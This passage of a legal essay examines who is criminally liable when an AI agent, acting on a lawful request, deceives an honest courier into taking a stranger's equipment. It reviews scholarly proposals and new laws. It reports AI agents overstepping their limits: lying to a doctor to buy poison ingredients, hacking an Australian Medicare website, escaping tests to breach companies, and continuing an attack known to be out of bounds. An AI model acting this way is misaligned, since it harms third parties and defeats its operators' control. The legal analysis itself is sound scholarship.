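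A careless user in Germany is criminally liable for a death only if the danger he created is the one that caused it. Under section 15 of the German Code, carelessness is also punishable only where a statute expressly says so, and no German statute makes negligent theft an offence. In version C, then, no one is guilty of theft under German law either, even if the user was extremely careless.

### Krook's five scenarios

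The difference between killing and theft makes it difficult to say how large the responsibility gap is in general. Krook tries to measure it by working through five scenarios:

- A misaligned agent goes beyond a lawful request. A user tells it to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to run it.
- A criminal user gets round the safeguards and has the AI agent help with a robbery.
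- An unknown user hides behind a VPN or a shell company.
- A group of users give the AI agent instructions, and it is unclear who prompted the crime.
- Several AI agents create and instruct one another, so that the user is a long way from whatever happens.

In each scenario he asks whether four parties are liable, which gives 20 outcomes:

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
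| Misaligned agent | No | No | No | Depends |
| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly | Depends |
| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends |
| Group of users | Depends | No | Unlikely | Depends |
| Several AI agents | Depends | No | Very unlikely | Depends |

Krook counts one outcome in which someone is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. He concludes that there is "clearly a need" for reform. His individual answers consist of one "yes", eight conditional answers, three that are "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and eight "no" answers. These match his totals if the two "unlikely" answers count as conditional and the "very unlikely" one counts as not liable.

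The bigger problem is that five of the nine "no" answers are for the AI agent. An AI agent is never liable under present law, so including it adds one "no" to every scenario, even the one where the user is plainly guilty. By the same method, a murder by letter bomb would have a partial responsibility gap because the bomb is not criminally liable.

Excluding the AI agent, only three of the remaining 15 outcomes are an unqualified "no". One is for the unknown user, who may be guilty even if nobody finds him. The other two are for the user and the developer in the misaligned-agent scenario, which closely resembles version C.

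Every scenario except the criminal-user one can end with no guilty human. If we accept Krook's answers for the user and the developer, the misaligned-agent scenario ends that way whenever the recruit is honest. The other three can do so only if the recruits were honest and none of the users had the required fault. The gap is therefore one kind of case that can arise in several settings, where no human had the required fault and the AI agent brought about the crime.

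Krook's answer for the developer in that case seems too generous. He says the developer is not liable for a misaligned agent because it did not foresee the crime, but accepts that it might be liable for criminal negligence if a user bypassed the safeguards. If anything, one would expect the developer to be more exposed to liability when its agent commits a crime in response to an innocent request, because it has nobody else to blame. When a determined criminal defeats the safeguards, the developer can blame the criminal, and Krook himself suggests that a sophisticated attack of this kind might break the chain of causation.

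He also writes that negligence by the developer "depends on recklessness", which confuses two tests. A developer who never thought of the risk can still be negligent if a reasonable developer would have thought of it.

### What people could foresee by late 2026

Krook makes an exception to his claim that users can't predict what an AI agent will do, which is for the obvious steps. If a user tells it to send an email, he can foresee that it will write one and press "send". Krook also expects users' responsibility to grow as the dangers become common knowledge, and during 2026 a good deal became public:

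- In February, a coder described how an AI agent had written and published what he called a "personalized hit piece" about him after he rejected its code, an episode that Krook recounts.
- In June, a team at Fudan University in China published *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), which tested AI agents that operate a real phone.
- In July, AI agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests deceived real software developers, as described earlier.
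- In early August, Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and breached other organisations.
- In late September, the Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had hacked a Medicare website.

The Fudan experiments are the closest to a recruitment case. The researchers ran AI agents built on nine models in 27 commercial apps and gave them harmful tasks, such as buying ingredients for drugs and explosives. The agents seldom refused and completed 68.8% of the tasks on average. In one run, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, persuaded an online doctor to write a prescription, and paid for an ingredient of a highly toxic substance. Much like the courier, the doctor honestly did something he would not have done if he had known the truth.

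The requests in that study were harmful from the start, so we can learn little from it about how often an AI agent will deceive someone when its user wants something lawful. But the Fudan team found that agents often recognised a request as harmful and carried it out anyway, so developers can't rely on a model's own judgement as a safeguard. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), another study of AI agents, also warns that they may follow criminal instructions and abet crimes.

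Reading about these incidents doesn't automatically make a user reckless, because having read a report is only evidence of what he realised when he sent his request. Many people who use AI agents have never heard of the AI Security Institute. If the charge is based on negligence, though, widely reported incidents count against a user even if he missed the news. In both cases the court must judge the user as of the date of his request. A user who let an AI agent hire strangers in January 2026 had much less warning than one who did so in December 2026.

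The risk must also be specific enough. Someone who knows that AI agents sometimes misbehave has not necessarily foreseen that his own agent may send a courier into a stranger's storeroom. Krook suggests that developers have already admitted the danger because several of their chief executives have predicted that AI may end the world. But such a general prediction is weak evidence that a developer foresaw this kind of crime. An internal test in which the model lied to a delivery driver would be far better evidence, even if nobody outside the company knew about it.

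Foreseeing a risk is also not enough, because people may reasonably take small risks. Krook mentions a formula that some lawyers use for negligence, which usually treats a person as careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size (B < P × L). Suppose one request in a thousand leads an AI agent to take a stranger's 4,000-pound machine. The expected loss is 4 pounds per request. If the user could prevent it by spending a minute approving each collection, and his minute is worth 50 pence, he is careless by this test if he doesn't. The numbers are invented, and a criminal court would not convict him on such arithmetic, because gross negligence requires far worse than ordinary carelessness. But the calculation shows why a cheap approval step is likely to matter in court.

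Developers bear more responsibility than users because they see test results and can change the product. Krook expects them to argue that they followed industry practice. In English civil law, a professional is generally not negligent if a responsible body of the profession would have done the same, although a court can reject a practice it finds illogical. As standards for testing AI agents develop, gross negligence will become harder to prove against developers who follow them and easier to prove against those who ignore them.

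Krook thinks another difficulty is that the common law seldom punishes people for failing to act. A well-known exception is *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), in which the owner of a car sat beside the driver and let her speed when he could have stopped her. Krook points out that a developer, unlike the car's owner, is not present when a stranger types a prompt. That is a fair point about a company that sold a model a year ago and doesn't know what its customers are doing with it, but it is less persuasive for a deployer that runs the AI agent on its own servers, receives its alerts and can switch it off.

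None of these incidents helps to prove an offence that requires intention. The user in version C could read about all of them, put the risk of a theft at one in a hundred, and still want only a lawful purchase. He would be careless and perhaps reckless, but not guilty of theft.

### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the Australian case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one government body, it hacked a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

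OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, at an address it uses for tip-offs from the public. According to the email, the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and had read some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Agency staff noticed the email about 36 hours later.

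OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so there was no one else in the chain to blame, and no recruit took part. The case was still difficult to prosecute, which suggests that the courier isn't the main obstacle in version C. The lack of fault would be just as much of a problem if the AI agent had done everything itself.

In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie could not say whether anyone had committed an offence. He gave unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant example, but called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". Under the Australian Criminal Code, the defendant must intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend". If that is true, even recklessly deploying the agent would not be enough for this offence.

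Others thought the company's decisions deserved more attention. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet, and that Australia should prosecute the company. Dana McKay of RMIT University called it "a bit disingenuous" to describe the agent as misaligned, since developers build these models to overcome obstacles. Their arguments may well show that OpenAI was careless, but not that anyone there knew the agent was going into a government server.

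OpenAI's agents attacked several other platforms during tests in July, but a prosecutor couldn't use those attacks to prove what the company foresaw in June, when the Medicare breach happened. By 12 August, though, OpenAI's security team knew what an agent like this could do when someone asked it to look up health spending. If the company had then run a similar agent with the same open access, and it had broken into another government's website, a recklessness charge would have been much stronger.

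In September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there would "obviously be legal consequences". By November charges looked less likely. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a report in the *Guardian* that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government hasn't published the findings of its review, so the decision can't be treated as a ruling that no offence took place. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", and ministers are now considering changes to the criminal law.

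### Finding fault in a company

Suppose the user in the storeroom case is a purchasing clerk, and the AI agent belongs to her employer. The clerk wanted to make a lawful purchase, but the company had told the agent to buy as cheaply as possible, and a manager had removed the requirement that a human approve each collection. A court may be able to convict the company even though it can't convict the clerk, but it first needs a way to decide what a company intends.

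Krook describes the traditional English rule that a company has a guilty mind only if somebody who represents its "controlling mind and will" has one, which in practice means a few directors and senior managers. A 2023 Act widened this group for theft, fraud and many other economic offences. A company now also commits these offences if a senior manager commits them while acting within the authority of the job. The Act counts anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business as a senior manager, so a regional head of purchasing might qualify. A bill introduced in 2025 proposed extending the rule to all offences.

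This would help only if the manager who removed the approval step had wanted cheap stolen goods, because the 2023 Act still requires a human being to commit the offence. An AI agent that spends millions of pounds of the company's money isn't an individual, even though it may have more influence over purchasing than most managers.

If the heater exploded and killed the receptionist, a prosecutor could use the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which has no equivalent in English law for theft. Under the Act, a company is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach, but no single manager has to be guilty of manslaughter. The prosecution could therefore combine one manager's decision to remove the approval step with another's failure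 to act on complaints.

Australian law pays more attention to how a company works. Krook relies on the law professor Elise Bant's theory of "systems intentionality", which finds a company's state of mind in its systems, policies and practices. He connects it with *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), where the High Court of Australia held that a college had acted unconscionably. The college had dropped two checks on new enrolments although it knew that recruiters might sign up people who did not understand what they were agreeing to. Many students ended up with debts for courses they never really took. Krook quotes a passage from the case under which a company can be responsible for "the actions of automated processes" that arise out of a system its senior people authorised.

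The company in *Productivity Partners* closely resembles the purchasing company, since both removed a check that had protected outsiders from whoever did the company's recruiting. But *Productivity Partners* was a civil case under consumer law, and it concerned unconscionable conduct, not theft. Krook would infer recklessness from a developer's poor testing and weak safety culture, and he accepts that this would require changes to the law. Even then, a company that never thought about safety would be negligent rather than reckless. The inference is much stronger if the company installed a safeguard against a particular danger and then removed it to save money, because its own records would show that it knew what the safeguard was for.

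The federal Criminal Code already goes part of the way by allowing a court to attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company whose corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. For offences of negligence, the court can look at the company's conduct as a whole, including poor supervision and a failure to pass on information. The purchasing company might be liable if its staff joked that the AI agent's bargains were stolen and nobody ever asked for a receipt. A single unexplained theft by an AI agent in a well-run company would prove very little about the company's culture.

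A prosecutor would also have to prove that the company performed the conduct element. Under the Code, what a company's employees, agents and officers do within the scope of their work counts as the company's own conduct. An AI agent is not an "agent" in that sense, but the courier may be one if the company hired him.

American federal law seems harsher because a company can be guilty of a crime that any employee, not just a senior manager, commits in the course of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. But somebody must still have a guilty state of mind, which American lawyers call "scienter". In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) argue that with an AI agent there may be no such employee. Both work at the law firm Wiley Rein, and Peterson defends companies against government enforcement.

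In one of Peterson and Nolette's examples, a struggling hospital has an AI agent send its bills to the government, with instructions to maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent decides that the hospital needs more money and starts using false billing codes. Federal health care fraud requires a person to act "knowingly and willfully", and no human at the hospital has done so. Peterson and Nolette say the staff were at worst negligent in not catching the errors. They also think a court could not easily rely on the agent's own "intent", even if the law pretended it had one, because its decision-making is too opaque.

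In the other example, an AI agent trading for a small firm places orders that it plans to cancel, in order to move the market. This practice, called spoofing, became explicitly illegal in 2010, but the firm had unknowingly trained the agent on an older version of the law. That mistake matters little, because a human trader who "knowingly" spoofed would know he planned to cancel his orders, and would usually be guilty even if he had never heard of the 2010 law. The firm's real defence is that no human there knew about the agent's orders.

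Both examples also end just before a prosecutor would become interested. If the hospital's income suddenly rose by a third while it treated the same number of patients, somebody in the finance department would probably notice. If she suspected false billing and told her staff not to look into it, she could be wilfully blind, and her knowledge could then count as the hospital's. Peterson and Nolette don't discuss this possibility. The gap they describe exists for a company whose staff honestly notice nothing, but it shrinks the longer the AI agent's crime continues and the more money it brings in.

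Some American courts have also let juries add together what different employees knew. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew large sums using several cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals. An appeal court upheld the bank's conviction and approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. In the storeroom case, one employee might know that the company had paid only 25 pounds for the machine, and another that it had come from somebody else's storeroom, so that together they would know enough to see that something was wrong.

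This approach works less well for intention. Peterson and Nolette cite a 2009 decision involving the tobacco company Philip Morris, in which an appeal court said that a company's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". The approach also doesn't cover facts that are only in the AI agent's log. If the log records who really owns the machine but no employee has opened the log, a court can't simply add that fact to what the employees knew.

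Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil law in the meantime, since civil statutes often require less fault and some allow the government to recover two or three times its loss. They may be right about the hospital, but civil law would be only a partial answer, because the main federal statute on false bills to the government, the False Claims Act, requires at least reckless disregard of the truth. A hospital that was merely careless would have to pay back what it was not owed, but would not face triple damages.

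## Proposals for cases in which no perpetrator can be found

Legislators could accept the result in version C of the storeroom case, since the law leaves many other losses to the civil courts. But the AI agent used a false story to get the equipment out of the storeroom, so the loss looks more like a theft than an accident, even though there is no thief. Lawyers have proposed new liability for almost everyone involved, including the AI agent.

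### Punishing the AI agent

Hallevy has proposed convicting an AI system as an offender in its own right, as well as treating it as somebody's innocent agent. In a passage that Abbott and Sarch quote, he argues that there is "no reason to prevent" criminal liability once an AI system satisfies every external and internal element of an offence. Courts already convict companies, and he sees no substantive legal difference between companies and AI systems.

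Version C would then be an ordinary case of innocent agency. If the log recorded that the equipment belonged to a stranger and that the courier needed a cover story, a court could find that the AI agent intended the theft and committed it through the courier. The prosecutor would not need a human with a guilty mind, but she would have to work out what sentence an AI agent could be given.

An example from Abbott and Sarch shows how odd this could be. Random Darknet Shopper, a program in an art project, had 100 dollars in bitcoin to spend each week on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and in 2015 Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy. A conviction would seem to have added little.

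Even so, Abbott and Sarch think that punishing AI could have some deterrent effect and would express condemnation of the harm. They reject it because of its drawbacks, which include conceptual confusion, harm to innocent people connected with the system, and the risk that an entity with criminal duties will gradually acquire rights. They would rather make modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and perhaps expand civil liability.

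Abbott and Sarch use "hard AI crime" for a case in which a machine does what would be a crime if a human did it, and no identifiable person is criminally at fault. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, try to deter such conduct without assigning blame. They would leave the criminal law for humans unchanged and create a separate system of sanctions, which an AI agent would weigh as disadvantages when choosing what to do.

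In their example, an AI trader gains 2 units from honest trading. Manipulating the market brings it 10, or 8 if the authorities find out, because its reputation suffers. If the chance of detection is 20%, manipulation is worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6 on average, so the trader manipulates. With a sanction of 100 for detected manipulation, the average falls to 0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, and the trader stays honest. If the chance of detection fell below about 8%, the same sanction would no longer deter manipulation.

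Economists have long proposed deterring human criminals in this way. Critics reply that people don't calculate so carefully and have a right not to be used merely to deter others. Nerantzi and Sartor think neither objection applies to a machine built to maximise a score. They would still limit the sanction, partly because the authorities might blame the wrong AI agent and because an agent should sometimes break a rule, for example in an emergency.

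In version C, the AI agent would have compared the expected sanction with the benefit of getting the equipment for 25 pounds, and would presumably have looked for a seller. This assumes that the agent chooses its actions by such a calculation, and Nerantzi and Sartor conceded in 2024 that agents of this kind were rare and mostly confined to laboratories. AI agents have become far more capable since then, but they won't necessarily count a fine as a cost when deciding what to do. Mythos 5, for example, continued its attack even when it could tell that the attack was out of bounds.

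Nerantzi and Sartor's partial answer is to require deployers to maintain a mechanism that makes their AI agents comply with the law, either by weighing sanctions when choosing how to act or by ruling out illegal acts altogether. *AI Crime*, a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law that is due to produce a book in 2027 or 2028, takes a similar view and would punish only the humans who leave out such a mechanism or delegate carelessly. This is sensible, but it turns a proposal about deterring machines into a duty on people.

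### Fining something that can copy itself

Krook doubts that anyone can punish an AI agent. If a court bans one instance (a single running copy of the model), the user can open a new chat window and start again. Banning the whole model also punishes every instance that did nothing wrong. Giving each AI agent an official identity number doesn't help if a new copy can get a new number.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI agent to speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other systems. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the AI systems no longer exist, and nobody can say how many separate agents took part.

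One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own but AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. The law would require it to have identifiable human owners. An AI system would have to present a secure digital certificate to act for the A-corp. A court would fine the A-corp itself, so it wouldn't need to identify which copy of an AI system had misbehaved.

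Arbel and colleagues expect the fine to influence AI systems because these systems need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. A system managing an A-corp would therefore be careful about which other systems it let spend the company's resources. A-corps that chose badly would lose money and eventually close. An AI system wouldn't need to be conscious or feel guilty for this to work, any more than a company does when it is fined.

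In version C, the A-corp that hired the courier could pay a fine, and its owner would lose money even if he was not guilty. Knowing the owner's name would not strengthen the case against him, because the police already know who the user is. The proposal is more useful against users who hide their identity.

The A-corp proposal also has two practical weaknesses. First, an A-corp with 40 pounds left in its account has little to lose, particularly if it was set up for a single job, so legislators would probably have to require a minimum balance or insurance. Second, an act without the certificate does not count as the A-corp's, so an AI agent could bypass the arrangement if it were able to hire the courier with the user's credit card. To prevent this, marketplaces would have to refuse any automated customer without a certificate.

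### Duties on users

Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. He doesn't define the offence. It could hardly be theft, which requires dishonesty, but it might be an offence of allowing an AI agent to take another person's property. If most people knew by the date of the request that AI agents sometimes trick couriers, the user in version C would be guilty, even if he had never heard of this happening and had chosen a reputable product.

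Many criminal lawyers would object that a user held strictly liable for a theft his AI agent arranged has done nothing to deserve a conviction. Supporters of strict liability can reply that speeding is also a strict liability offence and few people are troubled by that. This reply is persuasive if the penalty is a small fine. It is also more persuasive when the user could have prevented the theft by reading one message than when his AI agent gave him no warning and no chance to intervene.

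Krook's second proposal is an offence of deliberately bypassing an AI system's safeguards. It would not apply in version C, where the user bypassed no safeguards. It could help when a user has plainly tricked an AI agent into dropping its restrictions but the prosecution can't prove which crime he intended. Krook worries that it would catch researchers who test safeguards for good reasons. Legislators could exempt testing that the developer has authorised, but that would not protect researchers whose findings would be unwelcome to the developer.

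He also compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal who lets it escape. He bases this on the Animals Act 1971, which he describes as making strict liability depend on the keeper's knowledge that the animal is dangerous. But under the Act, the keeper of a tiger, or of any other dangerous species, is liable for the damage it does even if he thought it was tame. Knowledge matters for animals such as dogs, whose keepers are strictly liable only in narrower circumstances and only if they knew about the characteristic that led to the damage.

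Krook doubts his own analogy because a user may not know that their AI agent is dangerous. This ignorance would protect the keeper of a dog but not the keeper of a tiger, so Parliament would have to decide which keeper the user resembles. If the agent has booked a thousand train tickets without incident, its user seems closer to the keeper of a dog.

The Animals Act also deals with compensation, not punishment. The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is a closer model for a criminal offence, because it makes an owner guilty when his dog is dangerously out of control, even if he did not expect it to misbehave.

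### Duties on the recruit

Krook would extend strict liability for commonly known risks to the people whom AI agents hire. He also expects courts to develop a duty of reasonable care in dealing with AI agents, under which a worker who accepts a huge money transfer without asking questions would be negligent.

Strict liability would make the courier in version C guilty even though he was deceived. A duty to check would be less harsh, since he could comply by asking at the desk whose equipment it was. But it would punish a courier for being too trusting, and would replace the rule in *Atwal v Massey*, where the court quashed a conviction based on what the defendant ought to have known.

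The worker may also be unable to tell that the duty to be careful with AI agents applies to him, because he may think his client is human. Mehta and Deshkumar found that RentAHuman labelled nearly every poster "human". The instructions might not reveal the purpose of the job either.

Workers on such sites also have little bargaining power. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. If workers must do the task just to be considered, a rule requiring them to investigate the customer first will mostly make them lose work.

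Prosecutors may also use such a duty against the courier because he is the easiest person to find. Mukherjee and Chang warn that blame can fall on the nearest human, however little control he had. They cite a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber test car. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. Krook himself says that police may have a strong incentive to hold workers responsible if they can't identify anyone else.

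A narrower legal duty might be fair, requiring couriers to ask who owns the goods when they collect from private premises without paperwork, whether or not the customer is software. An honest courier could comply in a few seconds. In version C, the courier might have prevented the theft by asking someone at the storeroom, but asking only the AI agent would have achieved nothing.

### Duties on developers and deployers

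Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers whose AI agents cause systemic harm, and compares these developers to chemical companies that pollute a river. He uses "systemic harm" to mean damage to a whole society or economy, so the theft of one machine would not qualify.

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes an offence that could apply to smaller harms, depending on where legislators set the threshold. Slabe's main example is an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company. According to an outside investigation that he cites, about 700 agents took part. Instead of suing, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe thinks such a private arrangement can't mark the conduct as wrong, which is what he wants the criminal law to do.

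The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the defendant company developed and deployed the system, even if only internally. It would not have to prove that any human or machine intended anything. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

Slabe bases the proposed offence on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which makes a large organisation guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The existing offence would not cover version C, because the AI agent is not a person and the courier committed no fraud. Slabe's version avoids this problem because it depends on the harm, not on anyone having committed a crime.

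It is less certain to change the result in version C. A threshold high enough to spare companies from prosecution over every small mishap would probably exclude a 4,000-pound theft, unless the court could add together many thefts by the same system. The requirement that the defendant "developed and deployed" the system also seems to exclude a company that runs an AI agent on somebody else's model, such as the purchasing company in the earlier example, whose manager removed the approval step.

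Civil-liberties lawyers might object that a company could be convicted because it failed to prove its innocence. Slabe answers that the company holds the evidence about its precautions, and that English law already puts the same burden on companies for fraud. His answer is more persuasive for a large developer with test records than for a small firm that recently bought an AI agent. He would not abolish the defence, because he thinks convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express and could discourage useful work.

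Another proposal, which Slabe attributes to Mihailis Diamantis, would treat an AI system like an employee of the company that controls and benefits from it. Its acts would count as the company's acts, and courts would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. A single storeroom theft is not a pattern, so the proposal would be of little use in version C unless the AI agent had done similar things before.

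### AI agents designed to obey the law

Ideally, the AI agent would have refused to deceive the courier. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that developers should have to design AI agents that refuse illegal instructions and methods, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The agent would be loyal to its user, but only within the law. They would place legal duties directly on AI agents, as a complement to holding people liable. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies duties without full legal personhood as their central innovation and examines whether the law and the technology can support such duties.

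Older proposals involved translating statutes into computer code, which is unworkable for a word like "dishonest". O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI systems can now read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language, and that developers already instruct their AI agents to follow the law.

In version C, a law-following agent would have made sure that the owner had agreed to sell before it sent anyone to the storeroom. The law of theft is simple enough here, so the more serious difficulty is that the agent might be wrong about the facts. If it had mistaken the storeroom for the seller's warehouse, it would still have sent the courier, and the stranger would still have lost his equipment.

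A model can also recognise a rule and break it, as Mythos 5 did, which is a reason to test what AI agents do as well as what they answer. Design may make a difference, since Opus 5.5 never attacked in the simulations where Mythos 5 often did. However, Opus 5.5 may have suspected a test.

Someone must also be responsible when the design fails. Krook suggests that developers could have a duty to build law-following agents, deployers could be strictly liable for running any other kind, and users could have a duty not to use illegal ones. None of these duties exists yet, and scholars still disagree about the basics. More than forty of them met in August 2025 to discuss law-following AI, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim they reached a consensus.

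### Duties on marketplaces

A marketplace receives the job before the courier does and can refuse to publish it. Mehta and Deshkumar propose that sites label automated customers accurately, show whether a job was posted through a web page or a software channel, and warn workers about risky kinds of tasks.

An accurate label would have told the courier in version C that he was dealing with software, which might have made him less willing to take the AI agent's word about who owned the equipment. The site could also require every automated customer to have a named human sponsor. Arbel and colleagues, who argue for linking each AI agent to a person, compare such a link to the requirement that banks identify their customers. In version C the sponsor would be the innocent user, so his name would lead the police to the right house, but they would not find a thief there. The courier or the storeroom's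 receptionist might still be able to use the name to ring him and ask whether he had bought the machine.

Marketplaces could also screen the tasks themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for flagging postings, based on signs such as requests to create accounts, shared passwords, payment or contact outside the site, and large numbers of identical low-priced jobs. Applied to the 303 postings they had collected, the rules flagged 52, of which the researchers counted 51 as abusive.

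The result is encouraging, but it would probably be worse on new postings, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling these ones. They also did not count obvious tests and spam as false alarms, and they judged two borderline postings abusive on a second look, after the rules had caught them. They warn that a fraudster can easily evade the rules by rewording a request, keeping his messages on the site or splitting a large job into several small ones.

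The seven rules were designed for crude fraud, but a theft by deception can look exactly like a delivery. The storeroom job would not trigger the rules, because a request for one courier to collect one piece of equipment for 25 pounds contains no shared password, suspicious contact details or bulk order.

Mehta and Deshkumar's suggestion that a human approve high-risk tasks is more promising. Krook is sceptical of human approval in general because an AI agent makes hundreds of decisions, people stop paying attention, and it is often unclear which decisions are critical. But a decision to send a stranger to collect valuable property is easy to identify, and most users would have to approve one only occasionally.

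### New laws in force or under discussion

Legislators have begun to write rules on AI and crime, but most of these rules would not cover a case in which an AI agent deceives an honest person and no human wanted it to.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, imposes civil penalties for developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage someone to commit a crime. The Act does not cover version C, because nobody intended the AI agent to encourage crime and the honest courier was not committing one. It might not cover version A either, even though the user wanted the equipment stolen, because what his AI agent got the courier to do was not a crime for the courier.

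The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, directs the US Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". The law firm Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* explains that the order creates no new offences. Prosecutors might give higher priority to a criminal who had his AI agent trick an employee into revealing a password, but they would still have to prove the fault that existing law requires. The order does not help the owner of the storeroom, because nobody broke into a computer in that case.

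Slabe also describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits. These might reveal that an AI agent had a history of deceiving couriers. That history could help to prove what the developer knew if the agent deceived another courier, but the bill would not make the first deception a crime.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A rule like that might help the owner of the equipment when he sues, but it doesn't apply to prosecutions.

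The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering such a case. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort a person's decision in a way that causes significant harm to that person or somebody else. If the storeroom were in Paris, the ban might apply, because the courier acted on a false story and somebody else suffered the loss. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm. But a regulator would have to show that the theft of one machine was significant harm and that the deception was purposeful even though no human had planned it. Both points are arguable. A violation would usually lead to a fine for the company, not a conviction for theft. The Act largely does not cover people who use AI agents for private purposes.

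A British bill introduced in 2025 would extend companies' liability for their senior managers' crimes, but it would still require a guilty manager. Australian ministers have been considering changes to the criminal law since the Medicare breach. If they create an offence that covers only access to computers, it will not cover version C, in which the AI agent got past a person.

### Deterrence, fairness and proof

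The proposals differ in whom they would make liable in version C and in what the authorities would have to prove:

| Proposal | Who could be liable in version C | What the authorities would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Convicting the AI agent | The AI agent | That it intended the theft |
| A-corps | The A-corp, at its owner's expense | That its certificate authorised the hiring |
| Strict liability for users | The user | That the risk was common knowledge |
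| Offence of bypassing safeguards | Nobody | That someone deliberately bypassed them |
| Recruit's duty to check | The courier | That a reasonable courier would have checked |
| Failure to prevent harm | The developer, if the harm is large enough | That its system caused the harm |
| Marketplace duties | The marketplace, if it broke them | That a label, sponsor or approval was missing |

A case against the AI agent would be the hardest to prove, since its log doesn't reliably show why it acted, and convicting it would probably deter the least. Strict liability for the user or courier would be much easier to prove, but mainly because the prosecution would no longer have to show that the defendant was at fault. It would also deter couriers from taking honest work, since those who can't tell honest jobs from dishonest ones can only protect themselves by refusing them all.

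Developers, deployers and marketplaces are better placed to prevent further thefts because they see many jobs and can change how the system works. It also seems fairer to punish a company for omitting a cheap precaution than to punish a courier for believing a plausible message. A failure-to-prevent offence suits serious harm, where a full trial of the company's safeguards is worth the expense. For a theft from a single storeroom, a regulator could more easily enforce a rule that an AI agent must get its user's approval before hiring anyone to collect property.

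The approval screen should show the user the message to the courier, the address and proof of payment to the seller. If the AI agent told him only that his purchase was ready for collection, he would approve the job as innocently as the courier accepted it. In version C, the screen would show no proof of payment, only a charge of 25 pounds for the courier. An honest user would probably stop the collection. If the user approved it anyway, the prosecutor would have much better evidence of what he knew.
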